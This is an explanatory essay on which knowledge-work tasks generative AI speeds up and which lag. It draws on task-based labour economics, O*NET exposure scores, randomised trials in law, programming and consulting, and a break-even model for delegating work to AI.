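# How AI assistance changes knowledge work: which tasks speed up, which lag, and what follows for employment

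## Tasks, jobs and the claim to be tested

Knowledge work mainly produces information, analysis, decisions or communication. Knowledge workers include lawyers, programmers, analysts and support agents, many of whom now use generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. An AI assistant answers requests one at a time, such as to shorten a memo or explain a formula. An AI agent carries out a series of steps with little direction, such as finding the figures, comparing them with last year's and writing the memo. Both save a lot of time on some office tasks and little or none on others. The effect on a working week, a firm's staffing and eventually employment and pay depends on how jobs combine the faster tasks with the slower ones.

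### One job, taken apart

A management analyst studies how an organisation runs and recommends changes. O\*NET's *Management Analysts*, a profile in the US government's catalogue of occupations, lists eleven tasks with importance ratings out of 100. In an earlier edition of the profile, gathering information and conferring with staff about new procedures had the highest ratings, at 87 each. Analysing the data got 86, writing up findings and recommendations 81, and interviewing people on site 78. Every analyst in the survey used email daily, and 74% had daily face-to-face discussions.

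The week consists roughly of email, data gathering, analysis, drafting, meetings and decisions. An AI assistant may produce a passable first draft of the report in a minute, but that doesn't help with Thursday's interview with a warehouse manager who is reluctant to discuss overtime. Without the interview, there may be little worth drafting.

This is why economists who study technology and work look at tasks (single identifiable pieces of work) and treat a job as the bundle of tasks that one person holds. Machines rarely take over every task in a job. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, gave the example of cash machines, which took over many of a bank teller's functions but could not verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out change. The work within an occupation can also change while its title stays the same. Such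 changes accounted for almost half of the paper's estimate of how far computers had shifted demand towards college graduates.

The split also matters for pay. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value. One analyst can do both kinds of task in the same afternoon.

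### The older account: machines take what rules can describe

Autor and colleagues started from the fact that computers execute stored instructions. They trace this ability back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. They call a task "routine" if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. All other tasks are nonroutine, usually because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell." Most adults can steer a car through traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but nobody could write down the procedure.

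From this they predicted that computers would replace people in record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service, and in sorting and repetitive assembly in factories. They expected computers to make people more productive at legal writing, medical diagnosis, testing hypotheses, selling and managing, and to have little effect on cleaning and truck driving.

The formal model is one line long:

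Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital and L_N is nonroutine labour. Routine labour and computer capital are added together, so either can replace the other, and the price of computing sets the wage for routine work. As computers get cheaper, that wage falls and firms buy more C, which increases L_R + C. Each unit of nonroutine labour then produces more, because its marginal product is β × ((L_R + C) / L_N)^(1−β), which rises with C. Computers therefore complement nonroutine workers. A lawyer, for example, does better legal research with a fast and complete search of the case law.

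The three economists tested this on US occupations from 1960 to 1998, setting the average amount of each kind of task in 1960 at the 50th percentile. By 1998 nonroutine interactive work (managing, persuading) stood at the 62nd percentile and nonroutine analytic work at the 59th, while routine cognitive work had dropped to the 44th. These results are correlations, and the economists concede that the ideal experiment would need two identical economies, only one of which got cheap computers. The timing still supports their explanation. The shifts were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly, and the link between computerisation and task shifts was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before most of those industries had computers.

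### Why generative AI does not fit

People now routinely ask chatbots to attempt several of the tasks that the 2003 account left to humans, including legal writing. The account included a caveat, in a footnote, that pattern-recognising software such as neural networks was under development but had played little part so far. Generative AI is software of this kind. Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of text, and it picks up regularities that no one ever spelled out. It can produce an executive summary, for example, because it has processed a great many of them, even though nobody has written the rules for a good one. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides (Autor, 2026), identifies tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense as what separates AI from traditional computing.

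Learning from examples has widened the range of tasks computers can do, but the border of that range is also irregular, so correcting the border's position in the old account is not enough. A model that can draft a contract may fail at a step any office junior would find easy. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) noted that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could not tell the time by itself, but that giving it a watch was easy enough. Developers have since given models many such tools. This pattern, in which AI does one task well but does badly at another that seems equally difficult, is called the "jagged frontier", after an experiment with management consultants.

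Moravec's paradox, an older and related idea from robotics, is that high-level reasoning needs little computing power, while the perception and movement that people manage without thinking need a great deal. In their review of the social science, *Artificial Intelligence and work*, Deranty and Corbin (2022) use it to explain why cleaners and gardeners may be safer from automation than some professionals.

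The economic reasoning in the 2003 model holds up better than its way of dividing tasks between computers and people. When AI does part of the work on a product cheaply, the remaining human inputs can still become more valuable, provided the two are imperfect substitutes. But we can no longer identify those inputs by asking whether someone could write down the rules for the work.

### Automation and augmentation

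AI can contribute to a task through automation or augmentation. In automation, AI completes a step without a person's involvement, as when software reads an invoice, matches it to an order and files it. In augmentation, a person does the step with AI and checks the result, as when an analyst asks for a draft and then corrects it. The same tool can do either, depending on the step and how the firm has set it up.

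Chat records are not enough to tell which is happening. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of conversations with its Copilot assistant, separates the work the user is trying to do from the work the AI does. When an analyst asks how a spreadsheet formula works, for example, the user's task is analysing data and the AI's is teaching.

Automating a task also does not necessarily remove the worker. Autor contrasts ride-hailing, where technology removed the need for expertise but not for labour, with accounting, where it removed supporting tasks but not the need for expertise. Many more people can work as drivers now that the job does not require knowing the streets, which pushes fares down. Accountants who no longer add up columns have more time for the expert work that clients pay for. Counting automatable tasks would not distinguish these two cases.

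### Routine, repetitive, complex

People who discuss AI at work often use "routine", "repetitive" and "simple" interchangeably. This usage has a scholarly origin. The abstract of the 2001 working paper by Autor and colleagues glossed routine tasks as "(repetitive)", and only the published version included explicit rules in the definition. In actual work, a task can have one of these qualities without the others. The sorting below is illustrative.

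| Part of the analyst's work | Could written rules cover it? | Does it recur often? | Is it complex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the same figures from a database each week | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working out a single severance payment from a published formula | Yes | No | No |
| Answering staff emails about a new procedure | No | Yes | Seldom |
| Summarising one unfamiliar report | No | No | No |
| Recommending whether to merge two departments | No | No | Yes |

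A task is "complex" here if it is long or has many parts, depends on context, judgement or unstated knowledge, and is slow to check. Summarising an unfamiliar report usually meets none of these criteria, yet no programmer could have written the rules for it. A job's skill level doesn't show how complex its tasks are either. Deranty and Corbin point out that professional jobs contain plenty of routine activity and that many entry-level manual jobs contain little.

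Statistics blur the terms too. Lewandowski's *The global distribution of routine and non routine work* sets out the usual index of "routine cognitive" work, which combines three O\*NET survey items: the importance of repeating the same tasks, the importance of being exact, and how structured the job is. These items can conflict. In O\*NET's survey, 85% of management analysts called exactness very or extremely important, which raises their routine score, but 85% also had some or a lot of freedom to set their own tasks and priorities, which lowers it, so the average of the two is not very informative. *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, from Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, does better by keeping separate indices for repetitiveness and standardisation.

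### O\*NET and the making of an exposure score

Most estimates of AI's reach begin with the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), which the US Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET holds data on 923 occupations. According to its *Task Statements* file, the current release has 18,838 task statements, each belonging to only one occupation. A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0; the others are "supplemental". O\*NET groups tasks into more than 2,000 detailed work activities, which several occupations can share, and groups those into 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones.

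The ratings come largely from people who do the jobs and from occupational experts, so the catalogue lags somewhat behind current working practice. The August 2026 release updated 218 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), but new survey categories for remote work and digital collaboration have been left for a later release.

Labour economists had already used these task lists to estimate which jobs could move offshore or into people's homes, as *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) recounts. Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, adapted the procedure to language models. Human raters and GPT-4 went through the tasks and activities and gave each one of three labels:

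- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chat model alone could cut the time by at least half at equal quality.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone could not do that, but tools that developers could build around it would.

"Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The researchers scored each occupation by averaging across its tasks, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Suppose an occupation has four core and two supplemental tasks, for a total weight of ten. If two core tasks and one supplemental task are E1, the strictest score, alpha, is 5/10, or 0.5. If another core task is E2, the most generous score, zeta, is 0.7. The study's preferred score, beta, counts E2 tasks at half and is 0.6.

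Measured exposure depends heavily on the choice of score. With human raters, the average occupation scored 0.14 on alpha, 0.30 on beta and 0.46 on zeta. The labels are also less reliable than the rate of agreement suggests. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on about 81% of alpha labels, but both found about 15% of tasks directly exposed, and two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree about three-quarters of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was only 0.22.

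Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Their raters knew language models well but knew most of the occupations much less well, and barbers came out with surprisingly high exposure. An average ignores that some tasks have to wait for others, and a job may depend on skills that no task list contains. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) objects that most such indices treat an occupation as uniform, as if every analyst did the same work. Cohere (2026), an AI company, adds that a static score captures particular AI systems at one moment, yet policy analyses keep using it long afterwards. That last objection is stronger now, since the raters were judging chat models from the GPT-3.5 family, the generation before GPT-4.

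### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Exposure is an estimate of what AI could do, while adoption is how much people actually use it. Bick and colleagues define adoption for a task as the share of workers doing that task who use generative AI for it. The exposure scores they compared explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Time saving is the share of total working hours that AI frees, and job loss is a fall in the number of people employed.

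Exposure, speed-up and time saved can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. A firm has 100 analysts in an occupation with an exposure score of 0.6. Forty of them use AI for drafting, which used to take six hours of their forty-hour week and now takes three, including checking. The speed-up on drafting (old time divided by new time) is 2, and each user saves 7.5% of the week. Averaged over all 100 analysts, the time saving is only 3%, even though the technology worked as intended.

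That 3% equals the work of three full-time analysts. The firm could cut three posts, take on more studies, write more thorough reports, or not notice the saving because analysts spend the hours on email. The exposure score cannot predict which of these will happen, and Eloundou and colleagues defined it without distinguishing technology that assists workers from technology that displaces them.

### The claim

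A common summary of all this is that AI automates repetitive tasks while complex work lags. This is a reasonable first guess, but it combines three claims. The first is that repetition makes a task suitable for AI. Repetition may matter little, and suitability may depend instead on how short the task is, how much of the context fits into the request and how quickly someone can check the answer. The second is that AI "automates" these tasks, which implies that no person acts on the result, though much of the use may be augmentation. The third is that complex work "lags", which could mean that AI fails at it, or that AI speeds up parts of the work without shortening the whole.

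Speeding up a task eliminates a job only if several other changes follow, and any of them may not happen. A faster task shortens a workflow, the sequence of steps that produces a finished piece of work, only if the remaining steps do not hold it up. A shorter workflow frees hours only if checking and new requests do not fill them. Freed hours change jobs when managers reassign tasks among workers. Whether the changed jobs are fewer, or worse paid, depends partly on how much more of the product customers buy once it costs less.

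## Which tasks AI speeds up most

AI saves the most time on writing, programming, analysing data and searching documents. The evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign the AI tool to people at random, and from surveys that ask workers about their own tasks. Trials measure time savings more reliably, but each covers only a few tasks. Surveys can cover hundreds of tasks but rely on people's estimates of their own time.

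### Early experiments with writing and code

The economists Noy and Zhang published one of the first trials of AI assistance in 2023, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They assigned 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and brief reports, and gave half the participants ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average. Graders rated their work 18% higher, and weaker writers benefited most.

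*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported an even larger gain for programming. The researchers asked developers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, took 55.8% less time than those without it, which made them about 2.3 times as fast. The task suited Copilot because a web server is a familiar exercise with a clear finish line, and two of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot.

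Gains in ordinary programming jobs were smaller. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave a coding assistant to a random subset of their developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) pooled the three trials, which covered 4,867 developers, and found a 26% increase in completed tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. If hours stayed the same, 26% more tasks means about 21% less time per task, well under half the saving in the web-server exercise. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers took longer with AI on their own projects.

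These results are also getting old. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the early literature tested assistants that complete code or hold a conversation, not agents.

### Newer trials in law, IT and design

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the earliest of several comparable trials in law, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

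*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources and bases its answers on them. Each of 127 students did two assignments without AI and two with each tool. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments, and LawNext (2025) reports better quality on four. The gains were especially strong for writing persuasive letters and analysing a complaint, which the researchers count as complex work. The work done with o1-preview contained some fabricated material, while the work done with Vincent AI contained about as much as the work done without AI.

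AI speeds up searching through files less, but still substantially. When a defendant never responds to a claim, the court issues a default judgment, but someone is supposed to check first that the plaintiff's papers are in order. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for this check in Los Angeles debt cases, whose files average 55 pages. It gives a recommendation on each of seven legal requirements and cites the passages behind it. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. The time saving reached 34% on requirements that called for extensive searching.

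The form of the AI's output also affects how much time it saves. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier trial with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut task time by 30%, while AI summaries alone saved no time. Careful readers probably go back to the document to check a summary, whereas a highlight takes them straight to the right passage.

The stage of the work can matter as much as its form. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial in which about 100 law students worked faster and produced work that was 50% to 70% better when they used AI to synthesise legal materials. When everyone later used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. The tasks were more structured than many real legal assignments, a limit that applies to most of this evidence.

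Outside law, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) covers administrators who write the policies for signing in to an organisation's systems. With an agent built for this work, they were 43% faster at equal accuracy, and 60% faster when merging overlapping policies. Average accuracy rose by 48%, with the largest gain in spotting missing protections, which requires looking at all the policies together.

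*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 50 designers and 50 product managers attempted three design tasks, with or without Figma Make, a tool that builds prototypes from written requests. Those with access to the tool took about 20% less time, and the difference was larger for product managers than for designers. The researchers work for Figma, and the figure covers only participants who completed the tasks. If the tool affected who finished, the two groups are not strictly comparable.

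### When the headline is larger than the time saved

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reported that AI raised the earnings per minute of consultants, data analysts and managers by 81%. Over 500 of them did tasks with one of 13 AI models or without AI. But the average time per task fell only from about 27 minutes to 25, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Both results can be true because a few very fast finishers can raise average earnings per minute a lot, even if the average time stays the same. Participants earned a flat $15 for acceptable work, before any bonus. Two people who each take 25 minutes earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, their average time is still 25 minutes, but their average earnings rise to $1.67 a minute. The 81% also depends on a baseline from a regression with controls. The unadjusted difference between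 the groups, from $0.98 to $1.47 a minute, is a 50% rise.

The gain in earnings was $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants had only a chat window, which may explain part of that gap. The evidence is stronger for the improvement in quality, which was 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

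Some accounting work is routine in the strict sense, but the main evidence on it is not randomised. Choi and Xie, of Stanford and MIT, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies. CFO Brew (2025) reports that accountants using AI handled 55% more clients a week, though the number of unique clients did not differ significantly. They also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, which the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) calculates as a fall from 21.6 days to 14.1, or 35%. These are calendar days, not hours of labour, and accountants who choose to use AI may have been quicker anyway.

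### The trials ranked

The table orders the randomised trials by approximate time saved per task. Gains in output per hour are converted to time saved, so a 50% rise counts as a third less time and a 130% rise as 57% less. The order is rough because the tools come from different years and the researchers measured different things.

| Kind of task | Study | Date | Sample | Tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
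| Writing one small program | Peng and colleagues | 2023 | Recruited developers | GitHub Copilot | 56% less time |
| Legal drafting and analysis | Schwarcz and colleagues | 2026 | 127 law students | o1-preview or Vincent AI | Productivity up 50% to 130% on five of six assignments |
| Managing sign-in policies | *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* | 2025 | IT administrators | Purpose-built agent | 43% faster at equal accuracy |
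| Short professional writing | Noy and Zhang | 2023 | 453 professionals | ChatGPT | 40% less time |
| Checking court files | Worledge and colleagues | 2026 | 66 law students | Custom assistant with citations | 26% faster |
| Everyday programming | Cui and colleagues | 2025 | 4,867 developers | Code-completion assistant | 26% more tasks, or about 21% less time each |
| Product design | Stewart and colleagues | 2026 | 50 designers, 50 product managers | Figma Make | About 20% less time among finishers |
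| Mixed consulting, analysis and management tasks | Merali | 2025 | Over 500 professionals | One of 13 chat models | About 6% less time, not significant |

Programming tasks rank both at the top and near the bottom for time saved, so the occupation matters less than the setting. Most of the large savings come from self-contained tasks where the person or the AI tool already has all the material needed.

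### Time savings across 156 activities

To compare a wider range of tasks, Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. They first asked how many hours respondents actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Respondents then picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how AI had changed the weekly hours each one took. Suh and Oh divided that change by actual working hours. For example, someone who works 40 hours a week and saves 30 minutes a day over five days has saved 2.5 hours, or 6.25%.

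This measure differs from the speed-up in the trials because it also depends on how much of the week a task takes. If a task takes one hour a week, AI can save at most 2.5% of a 40-hour week, even by doing it instantly. The ranking therefore favours tasks that are both quicker with AI and a large part of someone's job.

Suh and Oh report on the 156 activities that at least 30 respondents had chosen. Problem-solving and data analysis had the largest time saving, 11.8%, and developing educational materials had a saving of 9.8%. Coding and drafting documents were also among the activities with the largest savings. The mean saving across all activities was only 1.9%. Workers reported savings on 140 activities and increases on ten, mainly physical coordination and handling customer complaints. The task on which a user saved the most time accounted for about 70% of that person's total savings.

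The Korean survey had as few as 30 respondents for some activities, so an activity's exact rank means little. Nobody timed the work, and people's impressions of AI can differ from their results. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found that workers wrote better briefs when the software made them specify their goals first, yet rated the AI as less helpful. The survey's broad pattern is still credible because it matches the trials on writing, code and analysis.

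### Which tasks workers bring to AI

Bick and colleagues instead asked who uses AI for which tasks. They ran four waves of a US survey between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents. The full list of 2,000 work activities was too long to ask each person about, so respondents entered their occupation and saw the ten activities most important to it according to O\*NET's ratings. They ticked the ones they perform, 4.7 on average, and AI users marked those where AI regularly helps.

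Adoption was highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%), designing integrated computer systems (60%) and analysing data for trends (58%). Respondents reported no use for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients, but also none for arranging deliveries or recording service or repair work, which are closer to office tasks. Some of these figures rest on as few as 20 responses, so a figure of zero means only that use is rare.

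No task exceeded 70%. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in AI use, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Some people use AI for nearly everything they can, while colleagues with the same duties do not.

AI adoption falls furthest short of predictions in clerical work. Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's adoption from the most generous of the exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues. They expected 61% of medical secretaries to use AI and found that 17% did. They expected 52% of bank tellers and found 18%, and expected 56% of data entry keyers and found 27%. Adoption among chief executives exceeded the prediction, at 80% compared with 52%.

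The researchers suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technology skills or less incentive to adopt AI, and that standardised workflows, compliance rules and confidential data make it harder for them to use. Executives can decide how to do their own work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey does not test them. It also counts only AI use that respondents are aware of, so it would miss a model running inside an employer's claims or data-entry software. Low adoption among clerks is therefore weak evidence that AI could not do their tasks.

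### The trouble with chat logs

AI companies have another source, the conversations themselves. Researchers have sorted samples of chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot into O\*NET tasks and treated each task's share of the chats as a measure of the work AI does. Bick and colleagues object that this share mixes three things:

c = (ω × a × n) / C

Here c is a task's share of chats, ω is how common the task is in the economy, a is its adoption rate, n is the number of chats each use takes, and C is the total number of chats. Suppose 100 people write grant reports, 60% of them use AI, and each user needs one chat, for a total of 60 chats. If 300 people fix spreadsheets, 20% of them use AI, and each user needs five chats, the total is 300. Fixing spreadsheets then looks five times as important in the log as writing grant reports, although its adoption rate is only a third as high.

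They also object to how chats are sorted into tasks. An O\*NET task combines an activity with its purpose, but the software that sorts chats usually does not know the user's occupation. When an economics professor asks for help with data, the right O\*NET task is researching topics in the professor's field. The software may well choose "analyse data" instead, which is not on O\*NET's list for economics professors. The same thing happens with editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task.

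As a result, task shares in the survey correlate only weakly with those in chat logs from OpenAI (0.11), Anthropic (0.34) and Microsoft (0.10), where 1 would be perfect agreement. The logs hardly agree with each other either. However, a single oversized category accounts for at least half of each log's disagreement with the survey, and rank correlations are higher, from 0.35 to 0.57. Chat logs are therefore a reasonable guide to generic activities such as writing or coding, but a poor basis for estimating which occupations use AI. They also contain no data on people who don't use it.

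### How much of the task AI does

AI adoption can mean anything from asking one question to handing over the whole job. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) separates these cases. In July 2026, the research organisation and the pollster Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common work tasks. Among people who do each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. The share was 46% for data analysis and 39% for reading work documents.

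AI usually did only part of the work. Even in software design, only 10% of workers said it did all or nearly all of the task. Respondents saved time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% where it did most or all of it. In both groups, about one in six tasks took longer than before. Workers may now do some of these tasks more thoroughly.

One in five respondents said AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to pass to a coworker or contractor. The most common were data analysis (7.1% of respondents), reading documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%), although few people use AI for record-keeping.

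### Repetition is a weak guide

None of these trials varied only how repetitive a task was, so they cannot isolate the effect of repetition. Some repetitive work does gain, as the accountants' faster monthly close suggests. But handling complaints is also repetitive, and Korean workers reported that it took longer with AI. Writing persuasive legal letters, which differ every time, was among the tasks that gained most.

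The tasks with large gains start from text, code or data and produce more of it, and a model can do much of the work using only the material it is given. Some repetitive jobs fit this description, but others don't. Receptionists do far more repetitive work than computer scientists, yet in the survey by Bick and colleagues, 8% of receptionists used AI at work, compared with 87% of computer and information research scientists.

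## Why complex work gains less

A worker who hands a task to AI still has to explain it, check the result and sometimes do the work over. This takes little time for a short email, but for a long memo it can use up all the time the AI saves, even if the AI is good at writing memos.

### When delegation pays

Let m be the time a task takes by hand, c the time to instruct the AI, v the time to check its output, and p the probability that the output is usable. The worker spends c + v in every case. With probability 1 − p the output fails, and the worker does the task by hand after all, which takes another m. The expected time is therefore:

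c + v + (1 − p)m

Delegation saves time only if this is less than m, which means that c + v must be less than pm. Dividing by m gives the break-even condition:

p > (c + v) / m

AI assistance saves time only if its success rate is higher than the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work, divided by the time the task takes by hand.

In an example with invented times, an email takes 10 minutes to write by hand, 1 minute to request from an AI and 1 minute to check. If 95% of the drafts are usable and the rest have to be rewritten by hand, the expected time is 1 + 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 minutes, a fourfold speed-up. Delegating would save time as long as more than 20% of the drafts were usable.

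A memo takes 240 minutes to write by hand. Delegating it to an AI takes 20 minutes for the brief and 90 minutes to check the draft against its sources, and the 54% of drafts that are unusable have to be rewritten by hand. The expected time is 20 + 90 + 0.54 × 240, or about 240 minutes, so delegation saves nothing. It would save time only if more than about 46% of drafts were usable.

The time a single memo takes can differ widely from the average. It takes 110 minutes if the draft is usable, which saves the worker more than two hours, and 350 minutes if it isn't. Two colleagues who each delegate one memo could easily form opposite opinions of the same tool.

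The formula assumes that the worker catches every failure and then redoes the task from scratch. The second assumption is often too pessimistic, because people can repair a flawed draft. If repairs take half as long as writing the memo by hand, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes. Retrying with AI instead doesn't change the break-even rate. If each attempt takes c + v and has the same independent chance p of success, the expected time until one succeeds is (c + v)/p, which is less than m under the same condition as before. Second attempts may be quicker because the instructions already exist, but a model that got the task wrong once may well do so again.

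Workers don't catch every failure. If one failed memo in ten passes the check and causes 40 hours of extra work later, the expected total time for a delegated memo rises to about 356 minutes, nearly two hours more than writing it by hand.

The formula also counts only the worker's own time. If an agent runs for an hour while the worker does something else, the formula leaves out that hour.

### What makes work expensive to hand over

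Missing context raises c. A management analyst may know that last year's overtime figures used a different definition, that the warehouse manager distrusts head office, and that the director has already rejected one merger. If none of this is in the files, the analyst can either spend time writing it down or leave it out and accept a lower p.

Unstated standards have a similar effect. People can often recognise a bad recommendation without being able to specify a good one in advance, so they end up adding instructions each time they reject a draft.

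The more steps a task has, the less likely the AI is to complete it correctly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the AI gets each one right 97% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the AI completes the task correctly 54% of the time (0.97 to the power of 20). With five steps, it succeeds 86% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so this calculation understates their success rate, but it explains how a tool can seem reliable on emails and unreliable on projects.

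Errors that are hard to see raise v. Anyone who knows the schedule will spot a wrong date in an email, but finding a wrong figure in a memo may require reopening the spreadsheet it came from. Long office tasks are usually slow to check, but not always. A program that takes days to write may take only minutes to test if good tests already exist, so it can still be well worth delegating.

### Failures that pass the check

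In the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name, many skilled professionals did not notice when the AI was wrong. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

Some of the consultants developed a new product and planned how to bring it to market, an assignment with 18 subtasks inside the frontier of AI's capabilities. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that those with AI completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without it.

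The other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Solving it required combining figures from a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the correct answer. In the two groups with AI, 60.0% and 70.6% did, on average 19 percentage points lower.

The assignment with 18 subtasks gained a lot, so the number of parts doesn't explain the difference. The business case required people to weigh one source against another, and it was easy to accept a plausible answer based on only part of the evidence. People who did so probably checked too little, but this is an inference, because the result covers whether answers were correct, not how long people spent checking them.

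The researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the 19 points do not measure how often AI fails in consulting. The model is also old. The working paper came out in September 2023, and a peer-reviewed journal published it only in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). A current model might solve the case easily. The weakness in human checking is less likely to have gone away, and better models may make it worse if people get used to correct answers.

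Undetected failures also distort time measurements. A consultant who accepts a wrong answer spends only c + v, so a timesheet would show a saving even though the client bears the consequences later.

Specialists who publish their work can miss errors too. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. The release also included formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check line by line, whereas few office documents come with anything comparable.

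### Experts have less time to save

The break-even rate also depends on m, so the same AI tool can help a newcomer and slow down an expert. Suppose instructing the AI and checking its bug fix take 20 minutes. A newcomer to the code who would need two hours to fix the bug alone gains if the AI succeeds more than 17% of the time, while an expert who would need half an hour gains only if it succeeds more than 67% of the time. The expert may check the fix faster, but also has more unwritten knowledge to explain to the AI.

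In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. With AI, tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even after the trial they believed it had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often spent time prompting the AI and checking its output without getting usable code.

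In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with more developers and newer tools. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR (2026) considers these data unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. If the developers and tasks that benefit most are missing, the estimates are too low. Asking the missing developers how much time they save would not fix this, since the first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be.

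The slowdown is therefore good evidence about experts using the tools of early 2025, but not about the effect of AI on programming today. The second experiment suggests that AI saves time, though METR could not determine how much.

### Longer tasks need more steering

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI's success changes with the length of a task. It analyses a million conversations from November 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and a million records from the API, the interface through which businesses connect Claude to their own software. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person, with and without AI, and judged whether the AI had succeeded.

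In the API records, the success rate fell from about 60% for tasks of less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, reaching 50% at 3.5 hours. In the chats, it fell much more slowly and would reach 50% at about 19 hours if the decline continued in a straight line.

Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users break long tasks into smaller steps and correct the AI along the way. Each API record contains only one request and one response, so it cannot show these steps or corrections. In terms of the formula, chat users accept a higher c to get a higher p. But chat and API users bring different tasks, so the difference between the two groups does not isolate the effect of steering.

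People also choose which tasks to give Claude. If they hold back tasks they expect it to fail, its success rate across all work of a given length would be lower than the recorded rate. METR's time horizons avoid this problem because they measure the length of task a model completes half the time on a fixed set of tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimated that when the company's research staff used agents, success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of different lengths. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figures exclude tasks whose outcome it could not determine.

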